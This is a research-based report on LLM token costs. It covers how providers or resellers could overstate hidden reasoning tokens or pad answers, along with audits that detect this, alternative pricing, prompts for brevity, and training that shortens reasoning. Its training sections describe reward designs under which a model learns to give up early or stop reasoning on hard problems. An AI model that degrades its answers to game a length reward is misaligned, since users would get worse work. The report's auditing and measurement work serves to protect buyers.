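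Hidden reasoning leaves much more room for false counts, because the buyer has no text to compare with the bill. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three published methods for auditing token counts. In the worst case, a provider could overstate hidden reasoning by an average of 1,469% without failing the audit, which would turn a correct charge of $100 into about $1,569. Even when the auditor could read all of the reasoning, the count could be about 51% too high. These experiments do not show that any company has overstated its counts.

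The company serving a model may not have developed it. A developer controls the training, default settings and list price, and has a reputation to protect across all its products. A reseller controls how it passes on requests and reports their cost. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, cite figures from one large marketplace, OpenRouter, which sends requests to more than 70 providers and handles 25 trillion tokens a week. (Leilei Chen led this team, which is separate from Lingjiao Chen's.)

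A reseller's incentive to pad answers depends on what it pays for tokens. If it buys them from a developer at $20 per million and sells them at $22, padding earns it only $2 per million, before allowing for lost customers. If it sells them at $18 to attract business, it loses $2 per million on padding, but it still makes $18 per million by billing for tokens that were never generated. An unusually low price is therefore a better reason to check a reseller's token counts than to suspect it of padding.

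A reseller that runs an open model on its own servers has a larger margin on each token, so it can profit from generating unnecessary ones. Buyers can usually get the same model elsewhere, which should make them quick to leave an expensive seller if they compare the cost of each task and not just the advertised rates.

Leilei Chen and colleagues studied padding that the model actually generates, which an accurate token count would not reveal. In experiments with four open models, they found that a provider could make average output more than ten times as long while accuracy fell by only 1.9 points on average. The more extreme versions read less naturally, so a provider that wanted to avoid complaints would probably have to pad less.

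The team then developed a test for buyers. It sends a service each question twice, once in its ordinary form and once with a prompt that should produce a longer answer. If the second answer isn't much longer than the first, the service may already be lengthening its output. On models the researchers controlled, the test detected lengthening 85% of the time on average across different rates of padding. It wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of honest services on average, but the false-alarm rate was 7.3% for one model given a harmless instruction to be helpful.

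In September 2026, researchers reported results for 15 third-party services that advertised OpenAI models. They flagged seven, using 20 multiple-choice questions per service. They warn that this doesn't prove any provider acted deliberately, because they couldn't see how the services were set up. They withheld the companies' names to avoid unfair accusations.

The pattern of results is another reason for caution. The test flagged none of the four services offering the older GPT-4o-mini, but seven of the ten offering models from the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 families. Newer models may respond differently to the longer prompt, and the researchers had calibrated the test on open models. Six of the seven flagged services also scored exactly 3, the minimum needed for a flag.

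The advertised model doesn't explain all the differences in score, however, since one service offering GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3 and another scored 0. They might have used different instructions, served models other than the ones they advertised, or padded their answers to different degrees. Chance could also account for some of the gap, since each score came from only 20 questions. Running the test many times on the same models bought directly from OpenAI would help separate these explanations.

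There is other evidence of trouble among resellers. Leilei Chen and colleagues cite earlier audits of commercial services, which found that some quietly substituted one model for another and that bills were off by as much as 62.8%. A wrong bill can be a mistake or fraud, but the buyer needs a way to detect it in either case. On present evidence, buyers have more reason to check resellers than to suspect large developers of padding for profit.

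### Other ways to charge

The effect of superfluous tokens on a seller's profit depends on what the buyer pays for. This table uses the same price and cost as before, $20 and $5 per million tokens, and shows how 1,000 extra tokens would change the seller's profit before any customers leave:

| Basis of payment | Tokens generated but superfluous | Tokens reported but never generated |
|---|---:|---:|
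| Tokens | +1.5 cents | +2.0 cents |
| Characters of visible text | +1.5 cents | 0 |
| Flat subscription | −0.5 cents | 0 |
| Successful result | −0.5 cents | 0 |

Charging by the character removes a provider's reason to overstate the number of tokens in visible text, because anyone can count the characters. Velasco and colleagues prove that only a price based on characters removes that reason completely when the price of an output is the sum of the prices of its parts. They suggest converting prices using the average number of tokens per character. If a token averages four characters, $20 per million tokens becomes $5 per million characters.

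Character pricing would also protect buyers from tokenizer changes such as the one in Opus 4.7, which split the same text into more tokens. The developer would have a reason to split text into fewer tokens, because it would earn the same amount with less computation.

The disadvantage of charging by the character is that the seller's margin would vary from one text to another. At $5 per million characters, a text with four characters per token brings in $20 per million tokens and leaves a margin of 75%. One with two characters per token brings in $10 and leaves 50%, and one with a single character per token brings in $5, which only covers its cost. Sellers might respond by charging more for languages or kinds of work that produce short tokens. Velasco and colleagues' result allows different prices for different characters, but that would make bills harder to understand.

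Charging by the character doesn't discourage verbosity. A padded answer has more characters as well as more tokens, so the seller still earns more from it. Charging this way also doesn't help with hidden reasoning, because the buyer can't count the characters.

Buyers can already cap their spending, and the seller only has to enforce the limit. Caps protect a buyer from a disastrous bill, but as Leilei Chen and colleagues note, they don't reveal whether a service has inflated the bill. A buyer who allows 5,000 tokens for a task that needs 2,000 could still pay for 3,000 unnecessary ones. A tighter cap reduces that risk but is more likely to cut off a good answer before it is finished.

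Checking the token counts that providers report addresses overstatement more directly. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes an auditor that sends requests to a provider one after another and compares each reported count with the number of tokens the model would be expected to use for that text. The auditor adds up the differences until there is enough evidence of misreporting. In the paper's tests, it needed no more than about 70 outputs to detect misreporting, with less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider.

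The auditor needs the probabilities that the model gives each possible token. These are easy to get for an open model, but getting them for a private one would require cooperation or regulation. Hoque and colleagues found weaknesses in this method too. They argue that the underlying problem is that auditors rely on evidence supplied by the company they are checking, and they recommend evidence that the provider doesn't control. Secure hardware could confirm what a server ran, a cryptographic proof could show that the computation took place, or a third party could run the request again. Each would add cost or require access that providers don't usually give.

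Even a perfect count of the tokens a model generated would not show whether the task needed them. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) demonstrates this for a method in which a model answers the same question several times and returns the most common answer. The paper assumes that the provider has promised to stop once one answer is clearly ahead, and that an auditor can inspect every attempt. A dishonest provider could bill for real but unnecessary attempts even under the best possible audit that wrongly accused no more than 10% of honest providers. It could bill for more of them on hard questions, where the model's answers were more divided.

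Velasco and colleagues cite a proposal by Saig and colleagues (2025) to pay providers according to performance, which was meant to stop them from secretly using cheaper models. It would also give providers a reason to avoid unnecessary tokens, because they would bear the cost of every token and earn nothing from those that didn't improve the result.

A seller paid for each correct answer might stop reasoning too soon. If the fee were 50 cents and another 20,000 tokens of reasoning cost the seller 10 cents, the seller would generate them only if they raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 20 percentage points. But if a correct answer were worth $5 to the buyer, a gain of 2 points would justify the same cost. A higher fee would encourage more reasoning but leave the buyer with less of the benefit.

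Payment by results also requires someone to decide whether the seller has succeeded. A program can run tests on code or check a sum, but two people may disagree about whether a legal summary or a marketing plan is good enough. Sellers might refuse difficult work or charge more for it, and buyers might reject good work to avoid paying. Payment by results therefore suits tasks with checkable answers, where buyers can also measure waste most easily.

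A smaller change would be to keep per-token prices but publish what typical tasks cost. The Decoder calls for figures such as the cost of a standard task or a piece of real office work, and Artificial Analysis already publishes an average cost per task for its own tests. Sellers could still tune their models to do well on the standard tasks, and a buyer's work might be quite different. But buyers who compared costs per task would be more likely to leave a seller whose output grew longer without getting better. This would raise the elasticity in the profit formula, and once elasticity exceeds 1, padding no longer raises profit.

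## Savings and losses from asking for shorter answers

Buyers can ask for a shorter answer, even though they can't change how a developer trains a model or charges for it. A request of a few words often cuts the visible answer by half or more. Whether the savings are worthwhile depends on what purpose the omitted text served.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, gave GPT-4o-mini a problem about someone called Peyton, who plans a one-hour yoga class, a cooking class nine times as long, a half-hour cheese tasting, a museum tour half as long as the cooking class, and two hours of errands. The total is 17 hours. The length of the response depended on the instruction:

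| Instruction | Output tokens | Answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answer directly | 15 | 12.5 hours |
| Think step by step | 258 | 17 hours |
| Think step by step in less than 50 tokens | 86 | 17 hours |
| Think step by step in less than 10 tokens | 157 | 17 hours |

The ordinary step-by-step response worked out the time for each day, listed all five times again and then added them. Asking for fewer than 50 tokens cut the response by two-thirds and kept the answer correct, though the response still exceeded the limit. A 10-token limit was too tight to meet and produced a longer response than the 50-token limit did. Han and colleagues saw responses to other problems grow longer in the same way when the limit was too tight, and they call this token elasticity.

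The direct answer was the shortest and the only wrong one. GPT-4o-mini has no separate reasoning stage, so it can work through a problem only in its visible answer. Asking such a model for a short answer may therefore remove padding, reasoning or both.

### Shortening the working

Chain-of-thought prompts tell a model to write out its working. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Benefits of a Concise Chain of Thought on Problem-Solving*, tested a shorter version on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of ten tests. The ordinary prompt included a worked example and told the model to think step by step. The concise prompt used a shorter example and added "Be concise."

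Asking for shorter answers cut the length of GPT-3.5's responses by 48% and GPT-4's by 50%, with no statistically significant change in overall accuracy. But GPT-3.5's accuracy on the two maths tests fell by 27.69%, probably in relative terms. The maths tests supplied a fifth of the questions, so a fall of 27.69 percentage points would have lowered overall accuracy by about 5.5 points unless other subjects improved, but it fell by only 2.95%. GPT-4's maths accuracy did not fall significantly.

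Halving GPT-4's output cut the bill by only 23%, from $26.90 to $20.58, because most of the money was spent on input tokens. About a sixth of that saving came from the shorter example in the prompt.

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, went further and asked for no more than five words per step. A problem about how many lollipops Jason gave away then needs little more than "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8". They tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both with hand-written examples of this style in the prompt and with the instruction alone. The changes below are relative to ordinary step-by-step prompts, and the last column divides the tokens saved by the accuracy lost:

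| Model and prompt | Output tokens | Accuracy | Tokens saved per extra wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, with examples | 205 → 44 | 95.4% → 91.1% | 3,700 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with examples | 190 → 40 | 95.8% → 91.4% | 3,400 |
| GPT-4o, instruction alone | 278 → 76 | 94.8% → 84.4% | 1,900 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instruction alone | 249 → 74 | 90.4% → 65.5% | 700 |

At $20 per million tokens, Claude given the instruction but no examples saved 1.4 cents for each extra wrong answer, far too little to justify the errors in almost any use. Its accuracy was only slightly higher than the 61.9% it scored when it answered with no working. Xu and colleagues suspect that models see few terse drafts in training and so need examples to copy.

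Short drafts worked better on easier reasoning tasks. Both models got every coin-flipping puzzle right with 68% to 86% fewer tokens. On sports questions, Claude's average response fell from 189 tokens to 14, while its accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.3%. The paper's headline claim that the method can use as little as 7.6% of the tokens comes from the sports questions alone.

A fixed limit suits some problems better than others, so Han and colleagues had the model set a limit for each problem. They prompted it to estimate how many tokens the problem needed, then prompted it again to think step by step within that number. Across six sets of maths problems, GPT-4o-mini's average output fell from 461 to 149 tokens, its cost fell by 59%, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 81.0%.

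The average loss was small, but the loss on hard problems was larger. Accuracy rose by 3 points on GSM8K but fell by 8 points on college-level problems, from 78% to 70%. The stronger GPT-4o lost 4 points on the same problems. This fits the results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where shorter working also reduced the weaker model's accuracy more.

### Factual answers

Factual questions usually need less reasoning, so shorter answers should be safer. Poddar and colleagues found that the minimal answer made up only 42% of the text in ordinary responses, and they tested several ways of asking for shorter ones. The instruction "Only provide the minimal answer" shortened responses by about 60% on average and cut energy use by 28%. Setting a word limit for each question, predicted by a separate model, cut length by 53% and energy use by 26%. "Answer briefly" cut length by about 38%.

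In the best case, the minimal-answer prompt made responses 88% shorter and cut energy use by 58%. Energy fell less than length partly because the model still had to process the whole question.

Adding ten sample questions and answers to the prompt did not save energy on any model, because it made the input much longer and hardly shortened the output. This is a problem for methods like Chain of Draft, which rely on examples. Caching can make repeated examples cheap, but it doesn't help someone who asks only one question.

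Poddar and colleagues judged quality by how closely the wording of each response overlapped with a reference answer, and most scores rose. This is weak evidence that people would find the short responses as useful as longer ones. The reference answers were short, so removing anything extra tends to raise the score even if a reader would have wanted it. When the team asked the model Gemma-2-9B to leave out conversational remarks, it sometimes left out explanations too.

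The same instruction also shortens some models' answers much more than others'. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions with just the letter and a one-sentence explanation. The median response of large models fell by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78, while that of small models fell by only 15%.

### Whether hidden reasoning gets shorter

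Asking a reasoning model for a shorter answer saves little unless the request also shortens the reasoning. In OpenAI's sample bill of 1,186 output tokens, 162 are visible, so halving the visible answer would save 7% of the output.

Han and colleagues found that a token budget cut the average output of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 1,164 tokens to 678 on college-level maths, while accuracy fell by less than a point. These counts combine reasoning with the visible answer, so they don't show whether the budget shortened the reasoning. When the prompt asked for the answer alone, o3-mini still generated 602 tokens, nearly all of which must have been reasoning. If it reasoned for about as long under the other prompts, the ordinary step-by-step response contained about 560 visible tokens and the budgeted one about 76, which would account for the whole saving.

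Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, counted reasoning tokens separately. They asked DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 to use no more than 100 tokens for thinking while playing Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 2,301 tokens to 1,256, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. For o1, reasoning fell from 2,361 tokens to 1,952, and accuracy fell from 96% to 45%.

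The instruction shortened the reasoning, but to nowhere near 100 tokens, and performance fell sharply. The result for o1 is odd, because the model still averaged 1,952 tokens and so had plenty of room to reason. It may be specific to this prompt or this game. A request to think for at most ten seconds reduced performance less. It cut DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 38% with a loss of one point, and o1's by 10% with a loss of seven.

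Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tried larger budgets on two open models from the Qwen3 family, using GSM8K problems and repeating each test five times:

| Reasoning tokens requested | Qwen3-8B: tokens used | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-30B-A3B: tokens used | Qwen3-30B-A3B: accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 256 | 433 | 92.0% | 397 | 97.3% |
| 512 | 667 | 90.0% | 479 | 94.0% |
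| 1,024 | 735 | 89.3% | 565 | 96.7% |

Verma concludes that a requested budget is only advisory, because the models overshot the small budgets and mostly used less than the large ones. The budgets were indeed imprecise, but this conclusion understates the saving. Asking for 256 tokens instead of 1,024 shortened the reasoning by 41% in the smaller model and 30% in the larger one, with no sign of lower accuracy. School maths is easy for these models, so they probably didn't need all the reasoning they did with the larger budget.

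A general request to be concise seems to do less. *DoubtLess* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's token probabilities as it reasons. On two model families, the method removed about three times as much reasoning as a prompt asking for concision, so the prompt removed at most about a third of the reasoning. On another model, Qwen3-32B, the method removed 31%. If it removed a similar share on the two families, the prompt removed about 10%.

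Asking a model to "be concise" can shorten its hidden reasoning, but usually by less than it shortens the visible answer, and the amount is hard to predict. The tests that found this used open models and OpenAI models from 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would respond. Those models also have an effort setting, which affects reasoning more directly than a phrase in the prompt does.

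### Several questions in one prompt

Srivastava and colleagues got larger savings without asking for brevity, by putting up to 15 questions into a single prompt. This method is called batch prompting, and it is separate from the batching that providers do on their servers. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and o1 on 100 questions from each of 13 benchmarks. Going from one question per prompt to 15 cut the average reasoning per question from 2,950 tokens to 710, and average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 78.2%.

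One task was to give the last letter of each name in "Oswaldo José Luis Sheldon Tara". When DeepSeek-R1 was given this question alone, it found the right answer, "oésna", within a few hundred tokens, then kept reasoning for more than 5,000, partly about whether the accent counted. The request timed out before the model gave an answer. When the same question was sent with similar ones, the model answered them all. Failures like this count as wrong answers, so avoiding them explains some of the rise in accuracy.

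The rise in accuracy is less certain than the saving, so it is safer to say that accuracy held up. More than a third of DeepSeek-R1's gain came from a single test of scientific claims, where its score jumped from 71% to 97%, while o1's went from 70% to 71%. DeepSeek-R1's scores on two other tests also look swapped, because it appears to do badly on the maths test where o1 does well, and well on a much harder reasoning test where o1 does badly.

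Srivastava and colleagues don't know why the method works. Among other explanations, they suggest that a short first answer sets the pattern for the rest. Each prompt contained questions of the same type, so the method might not work as well on a mixed list. It suits a company with thousands of similar customer messages to sort, but not a person with one question.

### Cutting the text off

A word limit in the prompt is part of the model's input, so it can influence the whole response. An output cap only cuts the response off at a set length, without affecting the text generated before that point.

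Verma measured the effect with Qwen3-8B on all 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, with thinking mode off:

| Output cap | Average tokens used | Accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 256 | 235 | 51.6% |
| 512 | 286 | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 290 | 93.3% |
| 4,096 | 293 | 93.2% |

Lowering the cap on response length from 1,024 tokens to 256 saved an average of 55 tokens per problem but reduced accuracy by nearly 42 percentage points. The lower cap saved about 130 tokens for each correct answer lost, worth roughly a quarter of a cent at $20 per million tokens. In a similar run, 59% of responses hit the 256-token cap.

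Caps are even riskier in thinking mode. With a cap of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all of them on reasoning and never reached a visible answer. Its accuracy was 8.4%, presumably because the scoring program found a few right numbers in the unfinished reasoning. When the prompt instead asked for reasoning of at most 256 tokens, the model used 433 and got 92.0% right.

Raising the cap on response length from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased average use by only three tokens, since most responses had already ended. A cap is therefore useful for stopping runaway output, such as the 870,000-token response that Wani and colleagues reported, but not for shortening ordinary answers. Verma suggests testing several caps on a sample of the intended work and choosing one that very few responses reach.

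### Questions with a false premise

Asking a model to be brief can also make its factual answers less reliable. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) presents results from Phare, a benchmark from Giskard, which sells tests for language models. Some of Phare's questions assume something false, such as an agreement between France and Italy that never existed. A good response points out the mistake rather than inventing details about the agreement.

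Instructions such as "answer this question briefly" lowered the scores of most models that Giskard tested. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell the most, from 84% to 64%, and GPT-4o's fell from 74% to 63%. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) extended the benchmark to 17 models and also listed sensitivity to the prompt among the models' weaknesses. They work for Giskard too, so the finding still needs an independent check.

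Dora suggests that brevity does harm because rebutting a false claim well takes more words than accepting it. If someone asks in which year Einstein won his second Nobel Prize, a response that accepts the premise needs only a year, while a correct one must include the fact that he won only one, for 1921. A convincing reply to a conspiracy theory may take several paragraphs.

The impossible choice Dora describes, between a short false answer and an unhelpful refusal, arises only under very strict limits, so it can't be the whole explanation. A model told to "give only the year" has no room to correct the question about Einstein, but a model told to "answer briefly" has plenty.

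Another possible reason is that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro have no separate reasoning stage, so a longer answer gives them room to work through the facts, much as Peyton's problem needed more than 15 tokens. If that is right, a model that checks the premise in its hidden reasoning should lose less when the user asks for a short visible answer. Dora doesn't report a test of either explanation. Asking the model to answer briefly and to correct any mistake in the question might avoid much of the harm, and it would add only a few input tokens.

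### Asking again

A short answer saves nothing if it leads to a long second one. Poddar and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B how to connect an iPhone to an LG television to play music. The minimal answer was to use AirPlay 2 and make sure the television supports it. A user who doesn't know how to check that has to ask a follow-up question.

The experiments on prompts score each answer once and don't count follow-up questions. A simple formula gives an idea of how much they matter:

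**saving per question = tokens removed − extra chance of a follow-up × tokens in the follow-up**

Suppose a prompt shortens a 300-token answer to 100 tokens, and a follow-up takes 300 tokens. The saving disappears only if two-thirds of users ask again because of the shorter answer. But if the model generates 2,500 reasoning tokens before every answer, a follow-up takes 2,800 tokens, and the saving disappears if one user in 14 asks again. For each follow-up, the buyer also pays for the model to process the earlier conversation again.

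The time a reader saves may be worth more than the tokens. Two hundred tokens are about 150 words, which take nearly 40 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. At the average American wage that Sun and colleagues used, that time is worth 35 cents, while the tokens cost 0.4 cents. A follow-up question uses up some of the time saved, so a short answer works best when most readers need only the basic fact.

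Wrong answers can also make the savings look larger than they are. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 74 tokens with the Chain of Draft instruction alone and got 34.5% of the school maths problems wrong. If users noticed every mistake and repeated those questions with the ordinary prompt, the average would rise to about 160 tokens, still 36% less than the usual 249. But users would have to know which answers were wrong, and someone who already believes that Einstein won two Nobel Prizes has little reason to doubt an answer that gives a year for the second.

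## Training and controlling models to stop sooner

Users have to ask for brevity in each prompt. A developer can instead train a model to write less, and whoever runs the model can limit its reasoning in advance or end it early. Most tests of these methods count tokens, and few measure money or energy.

### Putting a price on length

The simplest kind of training subtracts something from the reward for every token:

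**reward = correctness − λ × length**

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is the price of length. At a price of 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, a right answer is worth 10,000 tokens. Suppose a model can write a right answer in 3,000 tokens or a wrong one in 200:

| λ per 1,000 tokens | Reward for the long right answer | Reward for the short wrong answer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
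| 0.1 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.08 |

Once λ passes about 0.36, the short wrong answer earns more.

A lower penalty can also do harm, because a model rarely chooses between certain success and certain failure. Suppose a careful attempt at a problem uses 3,000 tokens and succeeds 90% of the time, while a quick attempt uses 200 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time. At λ = 0.2, the average reward is 0.30 for the careful attempt and 0.56 for the quick one. Training then favours the quick attempt, even though a long right answer still earns more than a short wrong one. In this example, training favours the quick attempt whenever λ is above about 0.11.

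One remedy is to penalise length only when the answer is right. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) tested this with GRPO, a training algorithm that compares several responses to the same problem. All the runs rewarded short right answers with a weight of 0.3. The runs that also penalised long wrong answers, with weights of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10, all eventually collapsed into very short reasoning and lower accuracy. Even the smallest penalty, 30 times weaker than the reward, caused this by step 800. Training did not collapse when wrong answers carried no length penalty.

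Such a small penalty probably matters because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, four short and four long. Their rewards differ only because of length, so the short ones get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 0.10. Training therefore encourages the model to stop early on problems it can't yet solve.

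Other designs vary the length penalty by difficulty. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) applies most of the penalty to simple questions. It also assigns a reward of −1 to responses that exceed the maximum length, compared with 0 for ordinary wrong answers, because about 10% of the model's outputs in early tests had become abnormally long through repetition.

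Answers can also grow longer because of how the training software averages its results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes runs in which answers kept getting longer after accuracy had levelled off. It attributes this to averaging over all the tokens in a batch, which gives a right answer of 5,000 tokens ten times the weight of one with 500. The guide recommends either averaging within each response first or using Dr. GRPO, along with a hard cap on length. But averaging within each response weakens the penalty on long wrong answers, as described earlier. Dr. GRPO also gives every token in a batch equal weight, so it isn't clear why it would fix this problem.

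### Training a model to meet a stated length

A fixed price on length gives every user the same compromise between length and accuracy. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to follow a length stated in the prompt. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,500 tokens" to each maths problem, with a random number between 100 and 4,000, and used this reward:

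**reward = correctness − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|**

The vertical bars give the size of the difference in either direction. A right answer that misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.7. One that misses by 3,400 gets −0.02, slightly less than a wrong answer of exactly the requested length. A miss that large can happen only with extreme requests, such as 100 tokens for a problem that needs 3,500.

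This reward also encourages the model to use up tokens it doesn't need. After 700 training steps, Aggarwal and Welleck therefore trained a second version for another 120 steps, treating the stated number as a maximum:

**reward = correctness × [0.5 + 0.0003 × (maximum length − actual length)]**

The value in brackets cannot go below 0 or above 1. A correct answer exactly at the token limit earns 0.5. It earns 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens shorter and 0.2 if it is 1,000 tokens longer, so a correct answer that runs slightly over the limit still earns more than a wrong one. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so that the model is not rewarded for failing quickly.

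On maths problems, the exact-length model's average output came within about 3% of the requested length. Individual responses varied more, with a root-mean-square error of 18%. The average missed the requested length by 21% on general reasoning and 41% on general knowledge.

Aggarwal and Welleck compared both versions with the same starting model trained under a 4,000-token limit without length instructions. The exact-length version was about 1% less accurate, mostly because of AIME, where hard problems can need very long reasoning. The maximum-length version was as accurate as the comparison model. It was also better at short answers than Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size. Across four maths tests, it got 46.2% right with an average of 720 tokens, while the Qwen model got 41.0% right with 752.

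Models save tokens partly by checking their work less. Words associated with self-correction and verification appeared about half as often in 512-token outputs as in 4,096-token ones.

At least one developer has adopted the method. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Korean model with both rewards, using five limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. This training followed the model's main reinforcement learning and took about 300 steps with the exact-length reward and 100 with the maximum-length one. The extra training is modest for a company that already has the equipment, but a buyer of a closed model cannot do it.

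### SAGE-RL

Huang and colleagues shortened reasoning without penalizing length. Their method, SAGE, is a version of the search described earlier that compares whole reasoning steps and stops when one of the paths it has kept finishes reasoning. In SAGE-RL, two of the eight training responses to each problem come from this search and six from ordinary sampling. The reward depends on correctness. Because the short responses from the search are correct more often, they tend to receive higher rewards, and the model learns to produce similar ones. After training, the model can be used without the search.

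The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* gives the average result as 44.1% fewer tokens and 2.1% higher scores. The researchers trained four open models: the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, DeepScaleR and Qwen3-8B. They tested them on MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, OlympiadBench, AMC23 and Minerva, all of which are maths benchmarks. These are the results for AIME 2025, with accuracy followed by average response length:

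| Model | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with SAGE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 20.9%, 11,669 tokens | 24.1%, 8,263 tokens | 26.5%, 7,479 tokens |
| DeepScaleR | 25.4%, 9,310 tokens | 27.4%, 8,185 tokens | 27.2%, 7,704 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 37.1%, 12,540 tokens | 38.4%, 10,123 tokens | 38.0%, 6,583 tokens |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.3%, 18,342 tokens | 66.6%, 13,981 tokens | 66.6%, 10,052 tokens |

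Much of the reduction came from ordinary GRPO. On this test, adding SAGE shortened responses by a further 6% to 35%. Ordinary GRPO probably shortened responses partly because the training software limited them to about 8,000 tokens. A response that reaches the limit before giving an answer receives no reward, which discourages very long reasoning.

The average saving also depends on which results it includes. Across the four models and four benchmarks in the paper's main results, GRPO with SAGE cut tokens by an average of 37%, but DeepScaleR's savings were only 14% to 18%. Scores rose by about two percentage points on average, though the score of Qwen3-8B, the most accurate of the four, hardly changed. On AIME 2025, another version of SAGE-RL slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy, from 67.3% to 66.0%, according to Huang and colleagues' figures. The Decoder says this version halved the length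 of the model's responses, but also says that accuracy did not fall.

Training the smallest model took 30.2 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 27.1 hours for ordinary GRPO. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $725. The trained model used 1,967 fewer tokens per question on MATH-500. If tokens from a model this small cost 20 cents per million, the savings would cover the training cost after about 1.8 million questions. A popular service could reach that number quickly, but a small company might never reach it. Huang and colleagues measured tokens and training time, and The Decoder reports that inference time fell by more than 40% in most tests, but neither gives the energy saved.

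### Stopping during generation

Software can also stop a model's reasoning partway through, without retraining the model. It needs a sign that the answer has stopped changing, which could come from the model's own probabilities.

In Huang and colleagues' search experiments, a single likely end-of-reasoning marker was a poor sign that the model had finished. Judging each path by the average probability of all its tokens raised accuracy from 84% to 92%. When the search instead judged each path by its latest token and stopped as soon as the marker appeared among the candidates, responses averaged only 2,129 tokens, but accuracy fell to 79%. Requiring the marker to rank in the top half of the candidates raised accuracy to 89%, with an average of 2,609 tokens.

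Another approach is to ask the model for trial answers as it reasons and stop it when they no longer change. Caldarella and colleagues tested this on questions with images and concluded that early stopping reduced verbose overthinking by up to 50% but did not fix harmful overthinking. With full reasoning, the model reached a right answer and then lost it on 10.1% of questions. The rate rose to 14.1% when the stopping rule waited for two unchanged answers, and to 18.4% when it waited for five.

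The size of that increase is doubtful. Full reasoning contained a right answer at some point on 76.6% of questions and ended in one on 66.5%. With the five-answer rule, 64.3% ended in a right answer, and adding the 18.4% that reached one but ended in a wrong answer gives 82.7%. Cutting a trace short can't add right answers to it, so the figures must come from different traces or use different denominators. The fall in final accuracy is clearer evidence that the rule lost more right answers than it saved.

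A stable answer can also be wrong. Caldarella and colleagues used another model to classify the errors in 4,842 traces where a model reached the right answer and then abandoned it. Most errors came from misreading the image or from faulty logic, and arithmetic was not the leading cause for any model on any test. A model that has misread a picture may give the same wrong count five times in a row, and stopping early can prevent it from correcting the mistake.

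The trial answers also use tokens. If a trace has 60 steps of 100 tokens and each trial answer takes 20, stopping after step 30 saves 3,000 reasoning tokens but uses 600 on trials, for a net saving of 2,400. If the answer never settles, 60 trials make the output 20% longer. Testing every fifth step would cut this overhead by four-fifths, but the model would sometimes stop a little later.

Someone running an open model can set up these methods with little effort. A buyer who can't see or interrupt a closed model's reasoning has to rely on the provider to use them. Caldarella and colleagues counted reasoning steps, so their result doesn't give the saving in money or energy.

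Editing a model's reasoning after it has finished doesn't save the tokens already generated. Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, removed redundant steps and rewrote wordy ones, which shortened the reasoning by 31% to 53% while largely preserving accuracy. Their editing takes extra computation, but it could still help an agent that has to reread its notes many times, or a developer who wants shorter training examples.

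### Deciding before the reasoning starts

In adaptive thinking, the model chooses whether to reason about a request and for how long. Anthropic offers this in its Claude models, alongside the effort setting. It takes little work to set up, but the number of tokens remains unpredictable. Choosing in advance whether and how long to reason is also difficult, as Sun and colleagues found with effort levels.

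Tests of open models give some idea of how many tokens a model can save by learning when to think. AdaptThink, a method from 2025, trains models to make this choice. In Huang and colleagues' tests with the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it cut tokens by 43% on MATH-500, while accuracy fell from 91.6% to 88.9%. On the much harder AIME 2025, it cut tokens by 38%, and accuracy fell from 37.1% to 35.0%.

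A method that reliably recognised easy problems should save far more on MATH-500 than on AIME. The small gap suggests that the model partly learned to write less on everything. The gap was wider with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which saved 48% on MATH-500 and 30% on AIME. Training that model with AdaptThink took 33.8 hours, 25% longer than with ordinary GRPO. Huang and colleagues were comparing AdaptThink with their own method, so a test by an independent team would be more convincing.

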